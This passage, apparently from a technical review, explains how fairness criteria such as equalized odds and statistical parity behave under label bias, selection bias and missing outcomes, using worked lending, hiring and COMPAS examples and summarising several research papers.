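A bank can sometimes ignore group membership and still make useful decisions with equal error rates. In the example from Woodworth and colleagues, accepting everyone with a clean payment record worked because clean records were as common among one group's good borrowers as the other's, and the same was true of defaulters. Few real features are likely to meet this condition, and Tang and Zhang identify the example as a special case in which a deterministic rule suffices.

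Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024) estimated how much accuracy is lost by meeting fairness standards when features don't match, in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*. They used three datasets: American census records, Dutch census records and records of law students. For each, they generated a million artificial records, sorted them into 256 types of people, and calculated the most accurate classifier that met a given set of standards. The results therefore describe the best possible trade-off on the approximated data, unaffected by the flaws of any particular training method.

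When the classifier could use group membership, most group standards reduced accuracy only slightly if imposed one at a time. Strict combinations of these standards reduced accuracy more when the classifier could not use group membership. For example, when both accuracy and false positive rates had to be equal across groups, removing group membership lowered accuracy by a further 3% on the American census data and 10% on the law student data.

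They then added an individual fairness condition that applied only to types of people close to each other. Combined with even one group standard, this condition could reduce accuracy considerably, especially when the classifier could not use group membership. Without it, a classifier with equal accuracy across groups gave some neighbouring types drastically different chances of a positive decision. Leaving out group membership ensures equal treatment only for people whose other features are identical. A bank that wants to treat similar people similarly has to impose that as a separate condition, which may lower accuracy.

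How much accuracy the bank loses depends on how it measures similarity. Lazri and colleagues acknowledge that a different distance measure could change their results. A bank that counts only very close neighbours as similar has fewer pairs of people to treat alike, so it loses less accuracy but offers a weaker guarantee of individual fairness.

### Different solutions, different people

Solutions that are equally accurate and have equal error rates can still favour different people. Small and colleagues found five solutions for the credit data, and an applicant's chance of a loan can depend heavily on which one is used. The thresholds they report give black applicants with scores of 23 and 24 the following chances of a loan.

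| Solution | Accuracy for black applicants | Chance with a score of 23 | Chance with a score of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 81.483% | 0% | 97% |
| Two straight lines | 81.480% | 55% | 78% |
| Quadratic curve | 81.486% | 42% | 75% |
| Cubic curve | 81.487% | 63% | 83% |
| Fourth-order curve | 81.482% | 36% | 45% |

The solutions' accuracies differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and so do their remaining gaps in error rates. Yet an applicant with a score of 24 has a 97% chance under one solution and a 45% chance under another. An auditor who checked only accuracy and equalized odds would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

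Decisions can differ just as widely between models that don't use lotteries. Suppose two models each misclassify 200 of 1,000 applicants, and within each group both produce the same number of false positives and the same number of false negatives. Both are then 80% accurate, with identical error rates in each group. If no applicant is misclassified by both, choosing one model over the other changes the decision for 400 applicants, or 40%.

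This freedom could be useful if the bank chose openly. Small and colleagues suggest several rules for choosing, such as taking the smoothest curve or exposing the fewest people to chance, but these can conflict. The two-line curve removes the jumps for white applicants, but it widens the range of scores in which their loans depend on chance from 25 points to 42.5. For black applicants, it narrows that range from 61.5 points to 22.

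Another option is to combine several models so that the decision depends less on an arbitrary choice between them. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe one such method, published by Long, Hsu and colleagues in 2023. It equalizes outcomes across groups with little loss of accuracy and makes individual decisions less arbitrary, but training several models requires a lot of computation.

### Methods that pursue both standards

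Research on combining group and individual fairness is still at an early stage. In their review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that many papers mention both, but far fewer build both into a method or study the trade-off between them. They selected 16 works that do. Most of the methods build the two standards into training, usually by adding one penalty for differences between groups and another for differences between similar people. A designer can then trade one standard against the other by changing the penalties' weights, but the review found little guidance on how to choose them.

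Someone who has bought a finished model has fewer options, because only three of the 16 works in the review cover post-processing. These are the curves, Xu and Strohmer's adjustment, and a 2019 method by Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues that changes decisions in the uncertain region near the threshold. The 2019 method is computationally demanding, while computing the curves takes little computation.

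The evidence for these methods is also narrow. Most tests used the same few datasets, especially Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and few involved images or text. Only 56% of the studies had public code, and only one systematically compared fairness, accuracy and the computation required. Most methods also require data on everyone's protected attributes during training, which many organisations do not have.

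Some researchers doubt that the two standards have to conflict. Li, Wu and Su, in a 2022 paper cited by the review, propose that similar people should receive decisions that match the true outcome, and argue that this can improve individual fairness without reducing accuracy. On this view, some apparent conflicts come from biased data and would disappear if the records were corrected. But a bank that has only the biased records can't tell which conflicts those are.

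## Whether equalized odds on biased data produces the fair outcome

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from Group A and 1,000 from Group B. Half of each group is qualified, and the employer's classifier accepts exactly those people. The employer checks the classifier against records that are right about Group A but list a quarter of Group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
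|---|---|---|
| Accepted, listed as qualified | 500 | 375 |
| Accepted, listed as unqualified | 0 | 125 |
| Refused, listed as unqualified | 500 | 500 |
| True positive rate on the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate on the records | 0% | 20% |

The classifier makes no mistakes, but judged by the records, it seems to accept 125 of 625 unqualified people from Group B. It therefore fails equalized odds and looks too lenient towards the group whose qualifications the records understate.

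If the employer applies the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, the solution with the fewest recorded mistakes raises Group A's false positive rate to 20% and changes no decisions in Group B, even though the records are biased against Group B. The employer accepts 100 of the 500 unqualified people in Group A by lottery. The recorded error rates are now equal, but true accuracy has fallen from 100% to 95%. The true false positive rate, which was zero in both groups, has risen to 20% in Group A and is still zero in Group B.

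Group B loses places if the employer has only 1,000 to fill. The best solution under equalized odds then gives about 545 places to Group A and 455 to Group B. About 45 qualified people in each group lose their places, and 91 unqualified people from Group A get them.

Equal opportunity would have changed nothing in either case, because the true positive rate on the records was already 100% in both groups.

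### Why the false positive rate goes wrong

As in Blum and Stangl's model, the wrong labels fell on Group B's qualified people at random, so they left the recorded true positive rate unchanged. But the mislabelled people have joined those listed as unqualified, and the classifier accepts them at the rate for qualified people. If w is the share of people listed as unqualified who are really qualified, then

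recorded FPR = (1 − w) × true FPR + w × true TPR.

In the example, w is 125/625, or 0.2. If two groups have the same true error rates and only one has mislabelled people, the records show a gap in false positive rates of

w × (TPR − FPR).

The gap grows as the classifier improves. With a w of 0.2, a poor classifier with true rates of 60% and 40% has a gap of 4 points, while a perfect one has a gap of 20. Equalized odds normally rewards better prediction, but here it requires a larger and more harmful correction for a better classifier.

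Liao and Naghizadeh proved a similar result for a firm that sets a score threshold for each group. If the firm learns its thresholds from records that mislabel some of the disadvantaged group's qualified people as unqualified, statistical parity and equal opportunity still hold when it applies those thresholds to correctly labelled people, but equal false positive rates do not.

Under statistical parity and equal opportunity, the firm meets the standard but still sets both groups' thresholds higher than it would with correct data, so it turns away too many people from each. When few members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, that group's threshold is more sensitive to small amounts of mislabelling under statistical parity than under equal opportunity.

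To test this, Liao and Naghizadeh treated the American credit-score data for black and white borrowers as the truth and understated black borrowers' chances of repaying in the training data. When they equalized false positive rates on the altered data, the true gap rose to about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point on the unaltered data. Equalized odds held up fairly well on these data, but Liao and Naghizadeh warn that it does not do so in general, and their tests on other datasets support this. Even fairly low bias led a lender with no fairness constraint to exclude black borrowers completely, which all the constraints prevented.

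*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares two problems in the training data: wrong labels for some of the disadvantaged group's positives, and too few members of that group. Wrong labels affected the gap in true positive rates much more, and even a small share of them could matter. If an employer can fix only one problem, fixing the labels looks like the better choice.

### When the records flatter the other group

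Even a perfect classifier can violate equal opportunity on paper if the records are biased. Suppose the records are right about Group B but list 125 of Group A's 500 unqualified applicants as qualified. The classifier rejects those 125, so it accepts only 500 of the 625 Group A applicants recorded as qualified, or 80%, compared with 100% in Group B.

Refusing 100 qualified people from Group B equalizes the recorded true positive rates with the fewest recorded mistakes. Accepting more people from Group A instead would add more recorded mistakes, because the records list most of those people as unqualified. Equalized odds leads to the same refusals. True accuracy again falls to 95%, but this time all of the loss falls on the disadvantaged group. Equalizing only the false positive rates would not have changed the classifier, since both are already zero.

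Arrest data may contain errors of this kind. If police overlook more reoffending in Group A, some of its reoffenders will have no recorded rearrest. A court that equalizes the chance of release between the groups among people with no recorded rearrest would then be comparing Group B defendants who did not reoffend with a mix of non-reoffenders and undetected reoffenders from Group A.

Liao and Naghizadeh find the same pattern for thresholds on a score. When unqualified people in the advantaged group are wrongly labelled as qualified, statistical parity and equal false positive rates still hold in reality, but equal true positive rates generally do not. They tested both kinds of mislabelling on the Adult census data, with women as the disadvantaged group, and on German credit data, with people under 30 as the disadvantaged group. They used a method that builds the constraint into training,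 and the results mostly matched the theory. The exception was on the German data, where equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) still held when unqualified older people were labelled as qualified. Only 15% of the people in that dataset were older and unqualified, so few labels could be corrupted, and the true positive rates were already high in both groups.

The fairness standards are less robust to errors in the features. Suppose a test understates the ability of Group B's qualified applicants but measures everyone else correctly. Equal false positive rates still hold, because the test measures unqualified applicants accurately, but statistical parity and equal opportunity fail. If the test misjudges both qualified and unqualified applicants in Group B, generally none of the standards will hold.

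### The fair world

Favier and colleagues suggest judging a model by how it would perform in a "fair world", one without prejudice. They imagine that a biased process has distorted the fair world's data, and ask which method would recover an accurate model of that world. On this view, according to *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024), a model is fair because it is accurate in the fair world, not because it satisfies a fairness constraint.

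A designer has to assume something about that world. Favier and colleagues consider two possibilities:

- Statistical parity: the groups have equal base rates, though their features may differ.
- "We're all equal": people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. Friedler and colleagues used this phrase for the belief that the groups themselves are alike, but here their base rates may differ if their features do.

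They combine each assumption with label bias and with selection bias. In both cases, a person's chance of being affected depends only on their group and true label, which the researchers admit is a simplification.

Neither assumption guarantees that equalized odds holds in the fair world. Under "we're all equal", base rates can differ, and when they do, the most accurate model usually has unequal error rates. Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal, because the features may predict success better in one group than in the other.

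Under label bias, a designer who believes the groups have equal base rates can check statistical parity on the biased data, because those data still contain the same people as the fair world.

Under selection bias, even the fair model can fail an equalized odds check. Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, half with a high value on some feature and half with a low one. In both groups, 80% of people with a high value and 20% of those with a low value are positive, so both base rates are 50%. Now suppose half of Group B's positives are missing from the data.

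| Group B | High value | Low value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives in the fair world | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Negatives in the fair world | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Positives in the data | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Negatives in the data | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Share positive in the data | 67% | 11% | 33% |
| Fair model's score | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Favier and colleagues prove that this kind of bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same number for everyone in a group. Here that number is one half, so the odds fall from 4 to 2 for people with a high value and from 1/4 to 1/8 for people with a low value.

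The fair model gives the correct scores, 0.80 and 0.20. Its average score is 0.50 in Group A but 0.44 in what remains of Group B, because most of the missing people had high values. An unconstrained model trained on the biased data would average 0.33 in Group B. Raising that average towards parity helps until it reaches 0.44, but raising it to 0.50 goes too far.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. The fair rule accepts everyone with a high value, which is 50% of Group A but only 40% of the people left in Group B (300 of 750). To reach 50% without changing Group A's decisions, the employer would have to accept one in six of the people in Group B with a low value. In the full population, that rule would accept 58% of Group B and 50% of Group A.

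The researchers prove that whenever selection bias works against only one group, the fair model keeps a gap of this sort, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. They use this result to explain why two of Wick and colleagues' fair models overshot.

The fair rule does satisfy equalized odds on the biased data. It accepts 200 of Group B's 250 positives and 100 of its 500 negatives, which gives rates of 80% and 20%, the same as in Group A. Under this bias, therefore, equalized odds is safe and statistical parity does the damage, the reverse of the opening example, where equalized odds damaged the perfect classifier.

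Experiments only partly support the theory. Favier and colleagues generated artificial data with equal base rates, added each bias in increasing amounts and averaged the results over ten runs. As the theory predicts, a method that builds parity into training did best of those tested under label bias but did poorly under selection bias. Reweighting the data, which should have corrected selection bias, did worse than expected. The researchers suspect that the type of model they trained responds weakly to weights, but they have no firm explanation. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, added both biases to real datasets that had shown little discrimination. They found that other characteristics of a dataset also affect how well a correction works, so knowing the type of bias may not be enough to choose a correction.

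### Identical statistics with different causes

Even with correct labels, we can't tell whether imposing equalized odds is fair from the statistics it relies on. Hardt and colleagues show this with two situations, recast here as lending decisions. In both, 88% of Group A and 12% of Group B repay their loans.

In the profiling case, a person's payment history depends only on whether they repay, plus random variation. Histories look the same in both groups among people who repay, and also among people who default. The lender can still predict better by using group membership, because Group A repays more often. The most accurate score adds one point to the payment history for members of Group A and subtracts one point for members of Group B. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender drops the group adjustment and uses the history alone.

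In the wealth case, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. Group A is wealthier, so to satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to subtract a point from Group A members' scores and add a point to Group B members' scores.

Take one applicant from each group with a most accurate score of 0.5, which means a 73% chance of repaying.

| | Applicant from Group A | Applicant from Group B |
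|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score under equalized odds | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Payment history, in the profiling case | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wealth, in the wealth case | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the profiling case, the applicant from Group B has a much better payment history. The most accurate score cancels that advantage because of the applicant's group, and equalized odds restores it. In the wealth case, the two applicants are equally wealthy, and equalized odds puts them two points apart only because of their groups. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

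The two cases are constructed so that the labels, groups and both scores have exactly the same joint distribution. A test is oblivious if it uses only the labels, groups and predictions. No oblivious test can distinguish the cases, whether it compares error rates, calibration or acceptance rates. If such a test rejects the most accurate score as profiling in one case, it must also reject the use of wealth in the other.

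Seeing the features wouldn't help a lender who didn't know what they meant. If a dataset contained payment history, group and wealth, and wealth exactly equaled history plus the group adjustment, either account of the causes would fit it. The lender needs outside knowledge, such as how people in each group come to have their wealth or payment histories. People who agree on the causes may still disagree about fairness. Someone who thinks the gap in wealth is itself unjust might welcome the correction in the wealth case, for the reasons Binns gives.

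### Records that cover only the people accepted before

Favier and colleagues study selection bias in which a person's true label affects whether they are missing from the data. In lending, people are usually missing because of the lender's past decisions, since it sees outcomes only for the loans it made. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses the term "residual unfairness" for the inequality that remains when a lender equalizes error rates on such data and then applies the resulting rule to everyone.

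Suppose Groups A and B each have 600 good borrowers, 300 with high credit scores and 300 with low ones. In the past, the bank lent to all 600 in Group A. In Group B, it lent to all 300 with high scores but only 100 of the 300 with low scores. Its records therefore contain 600 good borrowers from Group A and 400 from Group B.

| Good borrowers accepted | Group A, on the records | Group B, on the records | Group A, in reality | Group B, in reality |
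|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| High scores, plus half of the low scores in Group A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

A rule that accepts only high scorers treats good borrowers in both groups alike, but the records make it seem to favour Group B. The bank could correct this apparent imbalance by also accepting half of Group A's low scorers. The records would then show equal opportunity, but the old prejudice would persist, because a good borrower would have a 75% chance of a loan in Group A and only a 50% chance in Group B.

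Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The bank had lent to Group A's good borrowers even when their scores were unimpressive, but had demanded strong scores from most of Group B. The good borrowers in Group B's records therefore have higher scores than good borrowers in the group as a whole, so any threshold seems to accept more of them than it really does. For each group, let Δ be the true positive rate among all applicants minus the rate on the records, at the threshold the bank uses. If the bank has equalized the rates on the records, then

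remaining gap in true positive rates = Δ in Group A − Δ in Group B.

In the example, Δ is zero in Group A and −25 points in Group B, a gap of 25 points. Residual unfairness can also arise when the records overstate both groups' rates, as long as they overstate Group B's by more. Kallus and Zhou prove that the group given less benefit of the doubt in the past is then worse off. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, every rule that equalized true positive rates on the records at a level between 58% and 95% disadvantaged the underprivileged group in reality.

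Missing outcomes can also do harm when a lender guesses them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers labels that are correct for accepted people but may be wrong for refused ones. The true positive rate calculated from such labels is the real rate multiplied by the ratio of real positives to labelled positives. Suppose a lender accepts 300 of 500 good borrowers and labels only 100 of the 200 it refused as good. The ratio is then 500/400, and a real rate of 60% looks like 75%. In the opening example, the wrong labels did not change the true positive rate because they were equally common among qualified people the employer would accept and those it would refuse, whereas here only refused people are mislabelled.

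Kallus and Zhou also studied New York City's "stop, question and frisk" policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on records of stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, and imagined police using it to choose whom to search. They adjusted the model to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds on the records, then estimated its error rates for the city's whole population. The table gives the share of innocent people police would search.

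| | Rule adjusted for equal opportunity | Rule adjusted for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, on the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, in the city | 11% | 15% |
| Black, in the city | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, in the city | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, in the city | 20% | 22% |
| Other, in the city | 16% | 17% |

Both rules would search a smaller share of innocent white people than of innocent people in any other group. Under equalized odds, white people who carried weapons would also be the most likely to escape a search. The rule would miss 22% of them, compared with 12% of white Hispanic people with weapons.

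These estimates depend on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou knew how many people of each race lived in each precinct, but had no data on how suspicious the people police never stopped would have looked to an officer. They assumed that, within each race and precinct, these people resembled those police had stopped, including in the recorded reasons for suspicion. The direction of the result is plausible because police concentrated stops in certain precincts, but the exact percentages could be far off.

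If a lender has kept every application, it can correct its measured error rates by giving more weight to borrowers of the kinds it rarely accepted. In the loan example, the bank would count each low-scoring borrower from Group B three times. It would then find that accepting only high-scoring applicants gives a true positive rate of 50% in both groups. This works if past approvals depended only on information in the application, apart from chance, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If a loan officer had picked the most reliable low scorers after meeting them, those borrowers would not be representative of the low scorers the bank refused.

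### Outcomes that an intervention has changed

Records can be complete and accurate and still contain the wrong outcome for the purpose. A school that wants to give tutors to students who would otherwise fail has records of who passed, but some students passed because they had a tutor. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, argue that equalized odds should use the outcome that would have happened without the intervention. With Y⁰ for that outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, counterfactual equalized odds is the condition

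Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags a student as needing help.

In their example, a minority group has greater need, and 60% of its students who would fail without a tutor have had one, compared with 40% in the majority. The school adopts a model that flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of those who pass in both groups, so it satisfies ordinary equalized odds. Suppose tutoring prevents 80% of the failures that would occur without it.

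| Per 100 students who would fail without a tutor | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Had a tutor in the past | 60 | 40 |
| Passed because of the tutor | 48 | 32 |
| Failed | 52 | 68 |
| Flagged by the model | 46 | 58 |

The model treats students whom tutoring rescued as ones who don't need help, so it gets worse at finding students in need as the past tutoring gets more effective. The minority has more of these rescued students. If the school gives tutors only to the students the model flags, the share of minority students in need who get one falls from 60% to 46%, while the majority's share rises from 40% to 58%.

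Mishler and colleagues adapt Hardt and colleagues' linear programme to the counterfactual outcome, and let the designer choose how large a gap in error rates between groups to tolerate. Nobody can observe how a tutored student would have done without a tutor, so Mishler and colleagues estimate this from similar students who had none. This requires that one student's tutoring not affect another's results, that every kind of student have some chance of not being tutored, and that the data include everything that influenced both who was tutored and students' results. Their method combines a model of students' results with a model of who gets tutored, so it can be accurate even if each model is somewhat imprecise.

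They tried it on 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS data, treating more than three days in jail after an arrest as the intervention. They allowed gaps of up to five percentage points. In the table, a false positive is a defendant labelled high risk who would not have been rearrested if released.

| | Black defendants, before | White defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, after |
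|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The estimated overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. The method relabelled 9% of high-risk black defendants as low risk and 23% of low-risk white defendants as high risk, so the gap in false positive rates narrowed mostly because the method wrongly labelled more white defendants as high risk. The paper presents the test only as an illustration, because the data included few facts about each defendant and judges may have relied on facts that were missing from it.

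On calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, their model had only small gaps before adjustment, and the best adjustment depended heavily on how each kind of mistake was weighted. The method flagged almost nobody when a false alarm counted more than one and a half times as much as a missed case, and everyone when a missed case counted more than twice as much as a false alarm. Both solutions satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, but neither would be useful to the hotline.

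The counterfactual standard corrects for the effects of past interventions but not for wrong labels. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the estimate of who would have been rearrested after release has the same bias as the arrests.

### Which standard holds under which bias

The table below shows whether each standard also holds in reality when a designer imposes it exactly on the biased data. "No" means that it generally doesn't. "Positive" means qualified or otherwise deserving of the favourable decision, and Group B is the disadvantaged group.

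| What is wrong with the data | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of Group B's positives, at random, have negative labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some of Group A's negatives, at random, have positive labels | Yes | No | No |
| Some of Group B's positives, at random, are missing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes are missing for people refused in the past, with Group B facing a stricter test | Yes, if checked on all applicants | No | No |
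| An intervention changed more outcomes in one group | Yes | No | No |
| The features understate Group B's positives | No | No | No |

Equalized odds never does better than equal opportunity in this table, because equal opportunity is one of its two conditions. An employer who suspects that past managers overlooked talent in Group B therefore has a good reason to prefer equal opportunity. That reason disappears if those managers were also too generous to Group A, and the two prejudices could easily occur together.

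Neither kind of mislabelling affects statistical parity, because it doesn't use the labels. For the same reason, it can't adjust for a real difference in the groups' base rates, and when there is one, it rules out even a perfect classifier.

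## Whether real data can show that the fair outcome was reached

Checking whether a classifier has recovered the fair outcome requires comparing its decisions with the true labels. An employer that had those labels would already have trained the classifier on them. Employers can't use their own records instead, because if the records are biased, a perfect classifier can fail equalized odds on them and an unfair one can pass. Researchers have therefore mostly taken data that they treat as correct, altered the training copy in a known way, and tested the resulting classifier on unaltered data.

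### The recovery theorem with limited data

Blum and Stangl's theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built software for simulating biased data and used it to find out how many records recovery takes in practice.

The researchers simulated people with three features and put a fifth of them in Group B. Each group had its own best classifier, which accepted about half of the group. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to represent noise, then deleted some of Group B's positive examples from the training data. With these settings, Blum and Stangl's condition holds however many positive examples are deleted, as long as some remain. They measured success by fidelity, the share of people in undamaged test data who get the same decision from the trained model as from their group's best classifier.

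When the researchers imposed equalized odds during training, average fidelity was 84% with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. When they started with 300 records and deleted 90% of Group B's positives, the model agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of Group B. A sample that size had about 30 Group B positives before the deletion, so the model had only about three to learn from.

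With 3,000 records, a model with no fairness constraint came closer to the best classifier than a constrained one whenever 20% or fewer of the positives were missing. The constraint helped at almost every level of bias only with 30,000 records, even though the model was simple, with seven parameters. But the labels were so noisy that even the best classifier agreed with only 60% of them. A lender with more predictable borrowers might therefore need fewer records.

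Post-processing gave very similar results in this setting. With 300 records it sometimes couldn't run, because it needs a model that accepts some people and refuses others in each group. That ruled out 5 of the 50 runs when 90% of the positives were missing, and 8 of the 50 when 95% were missing.

Akpinar and colleagues also violated the theorem's assumptions one at a time, still with 30,000 training records. When the best classifier accepted 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B, and 40% of Group B's positives were missing, the constrained model's predictions matched the best classifier's for 42% of Group B, while coin flips would have matched about half. Fidelity also fell when the groups had different amounts of label noise, because the best classifier no longer satisfied equalized odds on the training data. Missing feature values barely reduced fidelity until one of the three features was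 blank for nearly everyone in Group B.

Under several of these changes, post-processing did worse than applying the constraint during training. Akpinar and colleagues explain that the training method could leave a small gap in error rates where closing it would greatly reduce accuracy, while post-processing had to close the gap completely. Cruz and Hardt criticise this kind of unequal comparison, so post-processing might have done better if it had also been allowed to leave a small gap.

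One demonstration with the same software shows how misleading a test on biased data can be. When the researchers scored the model on the biased data, a correction seemed to improve it more as the bias increased, but the correction brought no significant improvement on the undamaged data.

### Fairness methods on damaged datasets

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, ran a broader test with one synthetic dataset and four real ones (Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit). They kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive training examples and, independently, of its negative ones, which gave 100 combinations. In another ten settings, they relabelled up to 90% of the group's positives as negatives. They trained every method five times in each setting and did not alter the test data.

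Many of the fairness methods became both less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Logistic regression with no fairness constraint stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than methods designed for fairness. Two methods that reweight the training data performed well throughout, as did exponentiated gradient, which builds the fairness constraint into training. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing kept the gap in error rates stable under missing data on every dataset except German Credit, but its error rate was less stable than that of the best methods.

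Reweighting did better here than in Favier and colleagues' experiments, which fits their suspicion that the type of model matters. They used random forests, while Sharma, Deshpande and Shah used logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

A method can be stable without recovering the fair classifier. In these tests, the "undamaged" data is the dataset as published. For COMPAS, that means the rearrest records, so a method that reproduced the original results perfectly would also reproduce any bias in the arrests.

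### Wrong labels compared with missing people

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured how much each kind of damage matters for models trained without a fairness constraint, using five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. The researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or relabelled that group's positives as negatives, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the gap in true positive rates on undamaged test data, in percentage points.

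| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No damage | Whole group removed | 20% of its positives mislabelled | All of its positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
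| German Credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

The average gap across the eight rows is about 15 points both with no damage and with the whole group removed. It rises to about 21 points when a fifth of the positives are mislabelled and 39 when all of them are.

When a fifth of the labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training often gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for excluding anyone. The researchers warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest using scarce, well-labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing a model before using it for training.

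In the COMPAS row, the gap is 17 points with the original labels and 15 after the researchers relabelled every positive in the disadvantaged group. The other features in that dataset predict race only weakly, so the true positive rate fell for white defendants as well as black defendants. In the Adult, Crime and X-ray data, the features predict group membership almost perfectly, and the error fell mainly on the disadvantaged group. A small gap in error rates is therefore not evidence that the labels are sound, even when the gap is measured against the right answers.

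The researchers connect their work to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They say that the law leaves open how to do this, and propose a "data bias profile" with three measurements that need no clean labels:

- the difference between the groups' shares of the data;
- how well the other features predict group membership;
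- how much better a model separates positives from negatives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one.

The last measurement is meant to detect wrong labels. It rose in nearly every dataset as the researchers mislabelled more people, but barely changed on COMPAS. It has no threshold for too much bias. It can also be high when all the labels are right, if the features predict less well for one group. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ. A provider could use the profile to decide which datasets to investigate first, but not to prove that its labels are correct.

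### What recorded data can rule out

Data can at least contradict some explanations of how they became biased. Favier and colleagues derive conditions that data must meet if a particular kind of bias produced them, assuming that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label. They illustrate the conditions with two invented datasets. The numbers of people with a positive label in each are as follows:

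| | Dataset 1, men | Dataset 1, women | Dataset 2, men | Dataset 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Total | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

Even if men and women in Dataset 1 really have equal base rates, and wrong labels account for the recorded difference, the men's labels must be right. All 21 men with doctorates have positive labels. If qualified men had been mislabeled as negative at random, some of those 21 would have negative labels. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, so unqualified men haven't been mislabeled as positive. The men's true base rate is therefore 45/63, or 71%.

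Two thirds of women with doctorates have positive labels, so the records must have kept at least two thirds of women's true positives. The 10 recorded positives can then represent at most 15 real ones, a base rate of 41%. If the sample is large enough to trust these shares, the claim is false.

In general, let R be the share of a group recorded as positive, and let P and N be the highest recorded shares of positives and of negatives at any degree level. The group's true base rate must satisfy

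1 − (1 − R)/N ≤ true base rate ≤ R/P.

In Dataset 2, this gives a true base rate of between 33% and 83% for men and between 17% and 67% for women. The ranges overlap from 33% to 67%, so the two groups could have the same true base rate.

The results are reversed for a different claim, that men and women with the same degree have the same true chance of being positive. If this is true and wrong labels hide it, the women's shares recorded as positive at each degree level must be a straight-line function of the men's. Dataset 1 meets this condition, because each of the women's shares (0%, 50% and 67%) is two thirds of the men's (0%, 75% and 100%). Mislabelling a third of women's positives would produce this pattern. In Dataset 2, men and women have the same share at bachelor's and doctoral level but not at master's level, so the claim fails.

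No dataset can test the combined claim that the groups have equal base rates and that the observed difference between them comes from people missing from the data, because every possible dataset is consistent with it.

Even if a dataset passes a test, many different fair distributions could have produced it. The two accounts of Dataset 2 below both assume equal base rates and fit the records exactly.

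| True share of positives | If the records mislabel a fifth of women's positives | If the records mislabel a fifth of men's negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Men, bachelor's degree | 33% | 17% |
| Men, master's degree or doctorate | 67% | 58% |
| Women, bachelor's or master's degree | 42% | 33% |
| Women, doctorate | 83% | 67% |
| Base rate in both groups | 56% | 44% |

An employer that hires anyone with at least a 40% chance of being qualified should hire all 90 women under the first account but only the 30 with doctorates under the second. As Favier and colleagues point out, such accounts differ only in where the employer should set each group's threshold, and the records don't determine which thresholds are right.

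### A second measure of the outcome

An organisation can sometimes avoid this problem by measuring the outcome differently. Favier and colleagues describe how Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) exposed the bias in the American health-care algorithm by looking at patients' health instead of the cost of their care. Black patients were on average sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm had given the same risk level.

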